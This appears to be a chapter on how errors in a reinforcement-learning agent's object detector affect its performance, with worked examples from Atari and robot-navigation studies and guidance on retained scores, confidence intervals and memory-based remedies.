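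*Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Sharan and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of this kind with DiffSES, an agent whose policy is a set of mathematical formulas, one per action. Its vision system is SPACE, a network trained without labels to find moving objects. The formulas use the positions and velocities of the 16 objects that SPACE rates most probable.

The test used Adventure Island 3, a platform game. Zheng and colleagues saved copies of SPACE at four points in its training and retrained DiffSES on the output of each copy. They located the true objects by template matching, which searches a frame for stored pictures of each object. A detection counted as correct if its overlap with the true box reached 50%.

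| SPACE's training completed | Average precision | Reward | Precision lost | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.45 | 3,250 | – | – |
| 80% | 77.94 | 2,681 | 9% | 18% |
| 50% | 68.21 | 2,271 | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 41.66 | 1,091 | 51% | 66% |

Zheng and colleagues describe the drop in reward as almost linear. The agent keeps 82.4% of its reward when the detector, SPACE, has completed 80% of its training. But by then SPACE has already reached 91% of its final average precision, so comparing reward with training time makes the agent look more tolerant of a weak detector than it is.

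Reward rises roughly in a straight line with the detector's average precision. A line drawn from the worst detector to the best passes within 200 reward points of the other two. That line would reach zero reward at an average precision of about 20, so a given percentage drop in precision comes with a larger percentage drop in reward. Reward changes fastest between the best detectors, by about 76 points for each point of precision, compared with 42 to 44 lower down. If this pattern is real, losing a point of precision reduces reward most when the detector is good, but four detectors in one game, with a single reward figure for each, are too few to be sure.

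Retraining probably reduced the losses. The formulas start by imitating a neural network that plays from raw images, so a weak detector does not affect that network's choices. DiffSES could also adapt to each copy's typical errors. A policy trained on the finished detector might lose much more if it were suddenly switched to the 30% copy, but the experiment did not test this.

### When splitting an object does little harm

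SPACE sometimes reports one object as several. In Circus Charlie, where the player rides a lion through burning rings, it split a ring into four pieces and separated Charlie from his lion. Zheng and colleagues say this did little harm because the policy learned to use one fixed piece and ignore the rest. If the top left quarter of the ring is always at the same offset from the centre, its position is as useful as the ring's own, because a constant in the formula can correct for the offset.

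Average precision would penalize the same split heavily. If each piece covers a quarter of the ring's box, its overlap is 0.25, below the 0.5 threshold. The split then counts as one miss and four false detections, even though it may not have hurt the policy's performance. It would matter more if the pieces changed from frame to frame, or if the policy had trained on whole rings.

The evidence that splitting objects did little harm is indirect. DiffSES scored 3,549 in this game, while its image-based teacher scored 4,580. Without a run on unsplit objects, we can't tell whether the splitting caused part of that gap.

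### Labels and segmentation models in OC-STORM

Cutie, the vision model in OC-STORM, needs a few annotated frames of each game. Giving it fewer weakens the vision system without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of frames in Boxing and Pong, with agents that received only object vectors. More annotated frames made the agents' performance steadier. A single frame of either game can show every important object, but extra frames help because they show the same objects in different states.

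Zhang and colleagues settled on six annotated frames for each Atari game. They did not report how often Cutie lost an object with each number of frames, so their experiment shows the direction of the effect, but the results can't be plotted against detector quality. A tester could measure how often Cutie loses objects by comparing its output with OCAtari's object lists.

They also replaced Cutie with SAM2, a newer model that does better on video segmentation benchmarks. The table gives scores for 26 Atari games on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human level. OC-STORM is based on STORM, an agent that sees only a small copy of the frame.

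| What the agent receives | Mean, all games | Median, all games | Mean, 13 games with reliable detection | Mean, 13 other games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small frame only (STORM) | 114.2% | 42.5% | 147.7% | 80.8% |
| Cutie's masks | 107.2% | 35.5% | 142.4% | 72.0% |
| SAM2's vectors and small frame | 124.6% | 35.0% | 175.9% | 73.3% |
| Cutie's vectors and small frame | 134.8% | 43.8% | 186.2% | 83.4% |

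SAM2 had better benchmark scores than Cutie but produced the weaker agent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the two models represent objects. Cutie builds an object's vector from the visual features inside the object's mask, while SAM2 produces a vector meant for classification, which may lose the object's position. When they tested redrawing Boxing frames from the vectors, SAM2's worked about as well as Cutie's but needed more training. SAM2's vectors therefore seem to contain the position, but in a form that is harder to extract, which would matter for an agent with limited training.

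Another possibility is that SAM2 is worse at finding Atari objects. Both models learned from natural images, and doing better on ordinary video may not mean doing better at finding a two-by-four-pixel ball. Cutie also gave the higher score in only 15 of the 26 games, with SAM2 ahead in 10 and one tie.

Comparing Cutie's masks with Cutie's vectors is cleaner because the same model detects the objects in both cases. The mean scores differ by 27.6 percentage points, more than twice the difference between SAM2 and Cutie. Zhang and colleagues explain that masks shrunk to fit the world model lose small details, and that their ragged edges are hard to predict. How detections are represented for the policy can therefore matter more than which detector is used.

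The last two columns divide the games by whether the vision models can consistently find every object that matters. Both OC-STORM and STORM, which has no detector, score far higher in the games where detection is reliable, so the two groups of games must differ in other ways. OC-STORM's gain over STORM is a fairer measure, at 38.5 percentage points in the games with reliable detection and 2.6 in the others.

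Krull alone contributes 23 of the 38.5 points of that gain, as its score rose from 461% to 760%. Without Krull, the gain is about 17 points, still well above 2.6. In the other group, the small frame may have stopped OC-STORM from falling below STORM. A better detector would not solve every problem in that group. In Gopher, for example, the tunnels the gopher digs are important, but they are empty spaces that are hard to describe as objects.

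### Language models that make their own object lists

In some experiments, Baghel and Chopra gave the vision-language models true coordinates with added noise, so the models did not have to find any objects. In their main experiment, each model listed the objects in a frame, with labels and boxes, and then chose an action based on the frame and its own list. They compared this with giving the model the frame alone, and with giving it the frame and the true list.

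The F1 scores below come from 100 frames per game. Baghel and Chopra selected the frames so that they included hard cases, such as a ball near a corner. Each game column gives the scores with the frame alone, with the model's own list and with the true list.

| Model | Detection F1 | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.715 | −16 / −3 / −1 | 0 / 12 / 12 | 80 / 150 / 175 |
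| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.189 | −7 / −3 / −1 | 7 / 10 / 12 | 95 / 80 / 170 |
| GPT-4o | 0.124 | −5 / −6.5 / −3 | 7.5 / 8 / 13 | 130 / 65 / 185 |

Claude, which was by far the best at finding objects, did better with its own object list in all three games. In Space Invaders, Gemini and GPT-4o each scored lower with their own lists but much higher with the true list, so the harm came from errors in the lists rather than from having a list to read. The same thing happened in VizDoom, a first-person shooter, where Gemini made 11 kills from the frame alone, 4 with its own list and 13 with the true one.

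Gemini's list helped it in Pong and Breakout despite a low F1 score of 0.189. That F1 score is an average over three games and a deliberately difficult set of frames, so Gemini may have detected objects much better in ordinary play. The smaller differences in game scores could also be due to chance, since each score comes from only two runs.

Another weakness of the comparison is that each model both finds the objects and plays the game. Claude had the best object lists, but it also had the worst scores from the frame alone and therefore the most room to improve. To separate detection from play, a tester could let every model play from every other model's list. A tester could also vary the image size used for detection. Claude's average F1 was 0.68 on enlarged frames and about 0.31 at Atari's original resolution, but Baghel and Chopra measured only detection at these sizes. Giving Claude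 the same enlarged frame each time, with lists extracted at different resolutions, would show how detection quality affects a single player.

### True and predicted objects in robot navigation

Object-goal navigation allows larger tests with a fixed policy. A simulated robot starts in an unfamiliar home and must find a named object, such as a flower vase, and stop close to it. The objects in the simulated homes are labeled, so a tester can switch between true and predicted detections.

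*OVSegDT* (Zemskova, Staroverov and colleagues, 2025) used a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning to train a robot to find a named object. The robot's policy receives the camera image, the object's name and a mask that marks the object's pixels. The masks were correct throughout the main training run of 200 million steps. On types of object that had never been goals in training, the robot succeeded in 69.3% of attempts with true masks and 28.8% with masks from YOLOE, a general-purpose segmentation model.

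The loss occurred because the robot could no longer tell reliably when it had found its target, although it could still search. Failures to explore the home properly stayed at about 12% of attempts, but stops at the wrong object rose from 0 to 21.2%, and cases where the robot ignored the goal rose from 5.5 to 16.6%.

Zemskova and colleagues then adjusted YOLOE's confidence threshold for each type of object and removed near-duplicate names from its vocabulary. The robot's success rate rose to 35.6%. The detector's false-positive rate fell from 11.9% to 5.5%, while its rate of missed goals stayed at about 68%.

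Zemskova and colleagues then continued training the policy on YOLOE's masks. Success reached 44.7%, and the rate of missed goals fell from 68.5% to 61.3% with no change to the detector. They explain that the robot learned to choose paths from which YOLOE could see the goal. A detector's score therefore depends partly on the agent that steers the camera. A tester should compare detectors on one fixed set of frames, but needs the score on the frames an agent produced to explain that agent's return.

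Testing a policy on predicted objects when it has only trained on true ones can exaggerate how much a weak detector hurts performance. In *FOM-Nav*, Chabal, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a navigation model to choose its next destination from a map of the objects seen so far. When an automatic segmentation model built the maps at test time, a version trained only on true maps succeeded in 61.7% of attempts. A version trained only on automatic maps reached 73.6% with little more than half as much data. A version trained on both kinds reached 75.8%, and 86.6% when the test maps were built from true segmentation. Someone who had tested only the first version might have blamed the segmentation model for a drop in success that came largely from unfamiliar input.

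### Why a better detector score need not mean a better agent

*StopWatch* (Liu, Tian et al., 2026) tested one navigation policy with several front ends. The policy reads camera images and a text report of the objects in view and the distance to the goal. It was trained on true reports. In testing, it succeeded in 91.6% of episodes with true reports and 69.6% with predicted ones. The policy learned by imitation, so these results may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning.

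Liu and colleagues then used different vision-language models to write the object list. To isolate the effect of the list, they supplied the true distance whenever a model correctly listed the goal. Goal recall is the share of frames with a visible goal where the model listed it, while F1 covers all the objects in the list.

| Model that lists the objects | Goal recall | F1, all objects | Success |
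|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 83.2% | 48.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 89.7% | 57.8% | 72.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.9% | 58.6% | 81.4% |
| Liu and colleagues' model | 77.9% | 71.3% | 78.6% |

Neither score ranks the four models by how well the robot performs with them. Liu and colleagues' own model, a version of Qwen3-VL-4B trained for this task, has the highest F1 by a wide margin, but the robot performs better with Astra. F1 rewards a model for naming every chair and lamp in the room, even when the robot's goal is a vase. Astra's lead comes mostly from small goals, which the specially trained model often misses.

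Goal recall is a poor guide to success for a different reason. Luna and the untrained Qwen model detect the goal more often than Liu and colleagues' model, but robots using them succeed less often. Liu and colleagues attribute this to false detections, which recall does not count. A single false detection can make the robot stop in the wrong place, which ends the episode, whereas a robot that misses the goal in one frame may detect it in the next.

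An analysis of the 703 failures with the complete predicted report supports this. Liu and colleagues traced 34% of them to a false report of the goal, 26% to an underestimated distance and 9% to a missed goal. The last figure probably understates the harm done by misses, because each failure is assigned only one cause, based on how it ended. If the robot missed the real vase, wandered off and then stopped at an imaginary one, Liu and colleagues would count only the false report.

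In Pong, by contrast, misses could easily do more harm than false detections. A false ball far from the paddle may make the agent waste a few moves, but if the agent loses sight of the real ball just before it arrives, it loses the point. A detector score that predicts returns well in one task may therefore predict them poorly in another. Before using a score to choose a front end, a tester should run the agent with several front ends and check that the score ranks them in the same order as the returns.

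Accuracy scores also don't measure speed. Astra needed at least 9.3 seconds per step, compared with one second for Liu and colleagues' model. The simulator waits for the report, so the delay did not affect the robot's success. In a game that keeps running, the better detector's report would be out of date by the time it arrived, because the objects would have moved.

### What each approach controls

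Injected errors let a tester change one thing at a time. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 20% and everything else stays the same, the extra misses caused any drop in the agent's score. But the tester has to invent the errors. Zeroing a ball at random, for example, is a poor test of how an agent copes with a detector that misses the ball mainly near the paddle.

Real detectors make realistic errors, but they often make several kinds at once. A weaker copy of SPACE may miss more objects, place boxes less accurately and report more objects that aren't there, often in the same difficult frames. When the reward falls, the reward curve does not show which of these errors to fix.

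A tester can get some of both advantages by correcting a real detector's errors one kind at a time. When Liu and colleagues did this with their own model, correcting the distance whenever the model had rightly reported the goal raised success from 69.6% to 78.6%, and correcting the object list as well raised it to 91.6%. In Pong, the test program could run a real detector alongside the true object list, first restoring missed balls, then removing false detections, and finally correcting positions. The gain from each correction may depend on the order, because restoring a missed ball helps less while a falsely detected one is still in the list, so the tester should try more than one order.

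The same set-up can test whether simulated misses affect the agent as real ones do. The tester measures the detector's miss rate and how long its bursts of misses last, then removes objects from the true list to match. The tester compares the agent's return with its return in a run that keeps the detector's real misses but corrects its other errors. If the simulated misses lower the return less than the real ones, the simulation has left out something important, such as where on the screen the misses happen.

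## Scoring the loss of performance and comparing agents

A loss of ten points is about a quarter of the range of returns in Pong, but hardly noticeable in Krull, where good agents score thousands. To compare losses across games or agents, a tester has to put the returns on a common scale and then check that the differences are larger than chance would produce.

### The retained score

The retained score is the share of the failure-free score, measured above a random player's score, that remains at miss rate p:

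retained(p) = (R(p) − R_random) / (R(0) − R_random).

R(p) is the mean return at miss rate p. A retained score of 1 means no loss, 0 means the agent plays no better than a random player, and a negative value means it plays worse.

A random player scores −21 in Pong. The table applies the formula to the invented Pong agent from the earlier grid, the one that trained with complete lists.

| Miss rate | Return | Percentage of the raw score | Retained score |
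|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 13 | 65% | 83% |
| 20% | 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 40% | −14 | −70% | 17% |

At a 20% miss rate, the agent still plays roughly even games, which a random player never does. Yet the raw percentage shows a 90% loss of performance, because it counts a tied game as zero performance. When the failure-free score is negative, the percentage is meaningless. In the noise test by Baghel and Chopra, Claude's score fell from −0.6 to −2.2, which is 367% of the original score, as if performance had more than tripled.

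Raw percentages can also mislead when all the scores are positive. Zhang and colleagues report that OC-STORM scores 4,590 in the Atari game Battle Zone, where random play scores 2,360. If missed detections reduced the agent to random play, it would keep 51% of its raw score but have a retained score of 0.

The tester should measure the random player's return under the same settings as the test, including the episode length. Baghel and Chopra set the lower limit of their scale at the worst score they observed, −17 over 600 frames of Pong. Their noise test lasted only 300 frames, so a comparable limit might be about −8.5. Claude's loss of 1.6 points gives a retained score of 92% with a limit of −21, but 80% with a limit of −8.5.

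The formula is useless if the agent never learned to beat random play. In Freeway, OC-STORM and the random player both score 0, so the denominator is 0.

### Summarising a whole degradation curve

Two numbers can summarise how the retained score changes with the miss rate. The normalised area under the degradation curve is the average retained score over the tested range of miss rates. The half-score rate is the miss rate at which the retained score first falls to 50%.

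Zheng and colleagues removed crucial objects, such as the burning rings, from DiffSES's object list in Circus Charlie. The calculation below assumes that a random player scores zero. Each entry in the last column is the width of the interval between that row and the previous one, multiplied by the average of the two rows' retained scores.

| Miss rate | Reward | Retained score | Area since previous row |
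|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,690 | 1.000 | – |
| 0.3 | 4,200 | 0.546 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 3,500 | 0.455 | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 0.117 | 0.114 |

The areas add up to 0.446. Dividing by the tested range, 0.9, gives a normalised area of about 0.50. The retained score passes 50% between the second and third rows, and a straight line between them gives the half-score rate:

0.3 + 0.2 × (0.546 − 0.5) / (0.546 − 0.455) ≈ 0.40.

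Both results depend on the random player's score, and the area also depends on the range of miss rates tested, so readers need to know the score and the range. If a random player scored 500 instead of zero, the area would be 0.46 and the half-score rate 0.33. If the test had stopped at a miss rate of 0.5, the area would be 0.66, so areas are comparable only over the same range. A tester whose detector misses 5 to 20% of objects should calculate the area over that range, because the full area gives equal weight to miss rates that will never occur.

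The half-score rate is especially sensitive to errors in the retained scores where the curve is shallow, as it is here. If the retained scores at miss rates of 0.3 and 0.5 were both 5 percentage points too high or both 5 points too low, the true half-score rate could be as low as 0.30 or as high as 0.51.

An unrepresentative failure-free score would distort every point on the curve. DiffSES scored 3,549 in the comparison with its image-based teacher, less than half the baseline of 7,690. If 3,549 were the baseline instead, the agent would have kept 99% of its score with half the crucial objects missing. The two figures may come from different settings, which is a good reason to measure the baseline again as part of each failure test.

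### When the agent with the higher return loses more

Absolute and retained scores can rank two agents differently. At the highest noise level in Space Invaders, GPT-4o's score fell from 86 to 62 and Claude's from 53 to 52. With zero as the lower limit, which Baghel and Chopra used for this game, GPT-4o retained 72% of its score and Claude 98%, but GPT-4o still scored 10 points more.

Someone choosing an agent for a particular detector should compare absolute returns at that detector's miss rate. The retained score is better for measuring how much an agent depends on its vision system, or for averaging losses over games with different scoring systems. It is misleadingly high for agents that never learned to play well, such as the DQN agent in flickering Frostbite, so the failure-free return should always appear next to it.

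A tester can average absolute performance over several games using the human-level scale from the earlier Atari comparisons. The scale's upper reference is the same for every agent, so it ranks agents within each game in the same order as their returns.

Neither measure explains why one agent loses less than another. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) shows that comparing agents with and without memory can give a misleading answer. The agents had 32 steps to find and pick up a ball in a small grid world, and saw only part of the grid. An agent with an LSTM beat a smaller memory-free agent by 25 percentage points. When a memory-free agent of the LSTM's size also received the current time step, it came within 3.3 points. Most of the apparent benefit of memory had come from knowing how much time had passed. In tasks with a time limit, a tester should therefore give the memory-free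 agent the current time step and a network of similar size before attributing a smaller loss to memory.

### Variation between training runs and between episodes

Two agents trained in the same way can turn out differently, because training involves random starting weights and random exploration. A single finished agent also gets different returns in different episodes. If a tester trains n agents and plays m episodes with each, the variance of the overall mean is

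σ²_run / n + σ²_episode / (nm).

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Suppose that in Pong the standard deviation is 4 points between agents and 6 points between episodes.

| Agents | Episodes per agent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.0 |

Extra episodes soon stop helping, because they don't show how other training runs would turn out. If the tester treated 500 episodes from five agents as 500 independent results, they would calculate a standard error of about 0.3 instead of 1.8.

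How much training runs differ depends heavily on the task. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) includes data on 21 simulated control tasks and reports standard deviations between runs from 1% to 74% of the mean score.

When failures occur only in testing, each agent can serve as its own baseline. The next example uses five invented Pong agents.

| Agent | Return at 0% | Return at 20% | Loss |
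|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 8 | 13 |
| B | 19 | −3 | 22 |
| C | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| D | 21 | 2 | 19 |
| E | 19 | −2 | 21 |

The five agents' losses have a mean of 18 points and a standard deviation, s, of 3.9. The standard error is s / √n = 3.9 / √5 ≈ 1.7. With many agents, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the mean. With only five, the multiplier from Student's t distribution is 2.78, so the interval runs from about 13 to 23 points. With three agents, the multiplier would be 4.30.

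A graph should state whether its shaded band shows the standard deviation or a confidence interval. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains that the standard deviation describes how much runs differ, while the confidence interval describes the uncertainty in their mean. Zhang and colleagues shade the standard deviation of three runs in their plots for Hollow Knight, an action game.

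Agents trained at different miss rates are harder to pair. Some researchers start both training runs from the same random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random choices. But *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* found almost no correlation between runs that shared their initial network and first experiences, so sharing a seed may do little to reduce noise in the comparison.

### How many agents to train

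Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explained how to choose the number of training runs in advance. For two separately trained groups, a common approximation is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ².

Here n is the number of agents in each group, σ is the standard deviation between agents' mean returns, and Δ is the true difference the tester wants to detect. With these constants, the test has an 80% chance of detecting that difference and a 5% false-alarm rate. Halving Δ quadruples the number of agents needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement-learning post-training, applies the formula to the standard deviation it measured, 0.05. Detecting a gain of 5 percentage points then takes 16 runs per group, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes 99.

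In the invented Pong grid, training with failures gained 12 points at a 20% miss rate and lost 3 points with perfect vision. If σ is 4, three agents per group can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more, and the approximation underestimates this threshold for such small groups. Three agents per group might therefore be enough to confirm the gain, but confirming the loss would take 28.

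Reducing each run to a yes-or-no verdict makes agents harder to compare. Reveron-Fonseca trained 60 agents and tested each three more times. About 10 pairs of agents were enough to detect a 10-point gap in success rates. Detecting the same gap from verdicts on whether each agent had learned the task would take about 100 pairs, because 76% of the variation in the verdicts came from randomness in the evaluation. A claim that an agent "still solves the game" at some miss rate is also a yes-or-no verdict, so it has the same weakness.

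An interval from a few runs can be narrow by chance. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained agents with eight methods on eight simulated robot tasks, with 20 runs each. On average, the 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean on each side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, however, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to give similar results.

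### Bootstrap intervals and the interquartile mean

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the results, without assuming that they follow a bell curve. For a retained score, it works as follows.

1. Draw as many agents as the test had, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep each agent's returns at different miss rates together, average them across the drawn agents, and calculate the retained score from the averages.
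3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

For the five Pong agents above, the retained score is 56%, with an interval of about 48% to 64%. Averaging before dividing matters because an agent that never learned to play has a denominator near zero, which could make its individual retained score enormous.

The bootstrap is unreliable with very few agents. With three, one resample in 27 consists of the agent with the lowest return drawn three times. That is more than 2.5% of resamples, so the "95%" interval for the mean return runs from the lowest agent's return to the highest. If returns are distributed symmetrically, all three agents fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

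Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, that intervals from three runs were too narrow. They recommend the stratified bootstrap, which resamples runs separately within each game before combining the games. This method worked well with 10 runs per game on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, but a failure test in a single game produces far fewer scores. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, concludes from its own tests that bootstrap intervals need at least 100 runs per method and environment. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default, but Student's t when the results fit its assumptions, because the bootstrap generally needs more data to give a tight interval. With five agents in one game, it is probably better to report the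 t interval, along with every agent's individual result.

To average scores over many games, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight agents have Pong returns of 18, 17, 17, 16, 15, 14, 12 and −20. The ordinary mean is 11.1, but the interquartile mean, which uses only 17, 16, 15 and 14, is 15.5. The interquartile mean needs fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement, and a single extreme score cannot dominate it.

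In a failure test, though, the agent that scores −20 may be the most important result. If one agent in eight collapses when the vision system misses the ball, the interquartile mean leaves out that agent's score.

Episodes of a single agent raise a similar problem. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, point out that two policies can have the same mean return but very different spreads. They propose subtracting a penalty for spread from the mean:

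score = mean return − α × spread.

The user chooses α according to how much consistency matters. The paper's preferred measure of spread is the median distance from the median return, but this can miss the failures that matter here. If an agent scores 20 in three-quarters of its episodes and −20 in the rest, its median is 20 and the median distance from it is 0. The standard deviation, which the paper also considers, is about 17.

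### When the score rises with the failure rate

Claude's scores in the Space Invaders noise test were 53, 57, 57, 88 and 52 as the noise increased. Taken at face value, the fourth score means that Claude retained 166% of its performance, and the normalised area under the curve, 1.20, means that noise improved its play overall. There is no half-score rate because the score never fell to half its initial value.

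Chance is the most likely explanation, since Baghel and Chopra averaged only 10 runs per score in a game where random shots often hit something. Their apparent reversal between Claude and GPT-4o is equally doubtful. At the second-highest noise level, Claude had both the higher score and the higher retained score, so a tester who tried only one noise level could have confidently reported either result.

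Agents sometimes do score higher when they see less. Hiding the edible animals in Frostbite raised the median score of some agents, and the ten-frame DQN agent in flickering Pong played worse when it saw more screens than in training. To tell such effects from chance, the tester should repeat both the surprising condition and the failure-free one with new seeds. The failure-free condition should get extra runs in any case, because an unluckily low baseline raises the retained score of every other condition.

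Testing many conditions also makes chance findings more likely. If failures have no effect, 10 independent comparisons, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one apparent effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends correcting for this. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons.

### What training returns add and hide

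Unlike a test of the finished agent, training returns show how quickly an agent learns. Two agents might both reach 15 points in Pong at a 20% miss rate, with one needing only half as much play. Tomilin and colleagues measure learning speed by the area under the learning curve, divided by both the length of training and the best final return of any method they compared. The methods ranked differently by this measure than by final return. A tester who uses only the area could therefore mistake slow learning for a poor final policy.

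Exploration also lowers training returns. OC-STORM samples each action from its policy's probabilities, and its training objective gives a small bonus for keeping those probabilities spread out. Missing objects may also make the policy less certain which action is best, so it picks poor actions more often. A training return combines the loss from this random sampling with the direct harm from missing information. Testing the same saved policy with its most probable action at every step would help separate the two.

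The policy also keeps changing during training, so an average over the last 100 training episodes may describe many different policies. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) tested saved versions of each agent with exploration switched off. Over the last 20 versions, the typical standard deviation of a DQN agent's return was between 5.1 and 21.0 points, depending on the task and the DQN variant. For the study's own method, it was at most 0.6. Averaging several late versions gives a steadier estimate of what a training method produces, but a tester who plans to use one particular version has to test that version.

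### Reporting checklist

A report of a failure test should include:

- the type of error, the signal for a missing object, the exact definition of the failure rate, and the burst length in frames and agent steps
- the failure rates in training and in testing, and the number of training steps
- the mean return at every tested rate, including zero, and the random player's return under the same settings
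- the retained scores, the range used for any area, and the half-score rate or a statement that the curve never reached it
- a separate curve for each important object
- the number of agents trained, the number of episodes per agent, and each agent's own results
- the method behind each confidence interval, and what any shaded band shows
- which saved version of each agent was tested, how the tester chose it, and whether exploration was switched off
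- the full learning curves, if the results are training returns
- every condition tested, including those with no effect or a surprising one, and which comparisons the tester planned in advance

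## Making an agent hold up, and testing whether the change worked

A designer can help an agent cope with missed objects by giving it a memory, by letting failures occur during training, or by adding an input that does not depend on the object detector. To test any of these remedies, a tester needs two agents that differ only in the remedy, and has to run both with and without failures. The four returns answer three questions:

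- How much better does the agent with the remedy do when objects go missing?
- How much worse does it do when nothing goes missing? This is the cost of the remedy.
- Which agent's own return falls further when objects go missing?

The last question matters because a remedy can make an agent better at the task without making it any more tolerant of failures.

### Carrying a lost ball forward in memory

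Suppose an agent sees the Pong ball at (120, 99) and then at (121, 100), and the vision system misses it for the next three frames. The ball moves at constant speed, so an agent that remembers the ball's position and velocity can add the velocity to the position each frame.

| Missed frame | True position | Last known position | Position from memory | Error from 2 sightings | Error from 10 sightings |
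|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 122, 101 | 121, 100 | 122, 101 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Second | 123, 102 | 121, 100 | 123, 102 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Third | 124, 103 | 121, 100 | 124, 103 | 5.0 | 0.9 |

The position from memory is exact here because both sightings were exact. The last two columns show the standard deviation of the estimate, in pixels along each axis, if each sighting has an independent error of 1 pixel. With only two sightings, x₁ and x₂, the estimate after k missed frames is x₂ + k(x₂ − x₁), and its standard deviation is √((k + 1)² + k²). After three missed frames that is 5 pixels, which is worse than repeating the last known position. Fitting a straight line to ten sightings reduces the standard deviation to 0.9 pixels. Storing only the last two positions is therefore much less useful with a noisy detector.

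When the ball reappears, the agent has to combine the new sighting with its estimate. A Kalman filter, the standard method for this, weights the sighting by P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the estimate and R the variance of the sighting. On the fourth frame, the sighting would get 98% of the weight if the estimate came from two earlier sightings, and about half if it came from ten.

A neural network has to learn all this from experience. In the simpler of the two memory designs that Noronha and Liang tested in MEMBOT, their robot controller, the memory h is a list of numbers that changes on each step:

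hₜ = tanh(Wₕhₜ₋₁ + Wₒoₜ + b).

When the observation oₜ is missing, the program replaces it with zeros, so only the old memory and the constant b affect the new memory. The weights Wₕ could add a stored velocity to a stored position. But the same weights also apply when the ball is visible, and the memory then has to move towards the new sighting. Suppose we ignore the tanh and the weights average the estimate and the sighting equally. The zero that replaces a missing sighting would then turn an estimate of 122 into 61. An LSTM can avoid this more easily because its gates change how much it keeps and how much it overwrites.

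Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a world model that skips the update when an observation is missing. They compared it with the widely used recurrent state-space model on four simulated control tasks. The agents received only one image in every four to eight, with a flag marking the missing ones. The new model did significantly better, especially when random noise also disturbed the agent's actions. On the standard tasks, with every image present, the two performed about equally, which suggests that the new design improved tolerance of missing images without improving play in general.

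Becker and Neumann explain the difference with a story in which a person says that a box contains a hamster, but a cat jumps out. An observer who cannot revise the earlier belief has to conclude that hamsters can turn into cats. Similarly, a model's estimate of the ball's position may drift during a gap, so that the ball reappears five pixels from the estimate. If the model cannot revise its earlier estimates, it learns that balls sometimes jump five pixels in one frame. Becker and Neumann's model uses later images to revise earlier estimates during training, although it can use only past images during play.

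### Whether memory reduces the loss

MEMBOT shows why a tester needs all four returns. Noronha and Liang compared agents with and without memory on three simulated robot tasks. The table gives the agents' success rates when different shares of their observations were missing.

| Task | Agent | None missing | 20% missing | 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding a plate | Simple memory | 95% | 45% | 9% |
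| | LSTM | 51% | 27% | 5% |
| | No memory | 46% | 24% | 1% |
| Pressing a handle | Simple memory | 82% | 62% | 7% |
| | LSTM | 48% | 28% | 3% |
| | No memory | 39% | 20% | 1% |
| Closing a drawer | Simple memory | 54% | 58% | 62% |
| | LSTM | 72% | 72% | 66% |
| | No memory | 64% | 55% | 37% |

The simple memory doubled the success rate at sliding a plate when no observations were missing, and nearly doubled it when 20% were missing. The agents with and without memory each kept about half of their original success rate when observations were missing, so memory had made the agent better at the task but not more tolerant of gaps. In the handle task, the agent with the simple memory kept 76% of its success rate and the memoryless agent kept 52%, which is better evidence that memory helped with the gaps themselves.

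Noronha and Liang conclude that MEMBOT keeps up to 80% of its peak performance with half the observations missing, but this is true only of closing the drawer. On the other two tasks it keeps less than 10%. Success on the drawer task also changes least as observations disappear, perhaps because the robot can often finish the movement without looking again.

*From Pixels to Cooperation* (Akin, Sethi and colleagues, 2025), a multi-agent study, reported a much smaller loss. Two agents in a maze both had to reach a beacon. One could see the walls but not the beacon, while the other could hear the beacon but saw nothing. In the failure test, the program set the second agent's audio to zero on a random 50% of steps.

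| How the world model combines the agents' inputs | Audio intact | Audio missing on half the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, with weights that change from step to step | 91.4% | 85.2% |
| Simple fusion, which joins the inputs into one long list | 82.1% | 30.9% |

Akin and colleagues credit the world model's recurrent state, which can carry the beacon's likely position through a gap. But both versions have that state, so the comparison tests how to combine inputs, not whether memory helps. Attention can give less weight to an input that has gone silent, while the simple version applies the same learned weights to the zeros as to real audio. The gaps were also probably short, lasting two steps on average if the program chose each step independently.

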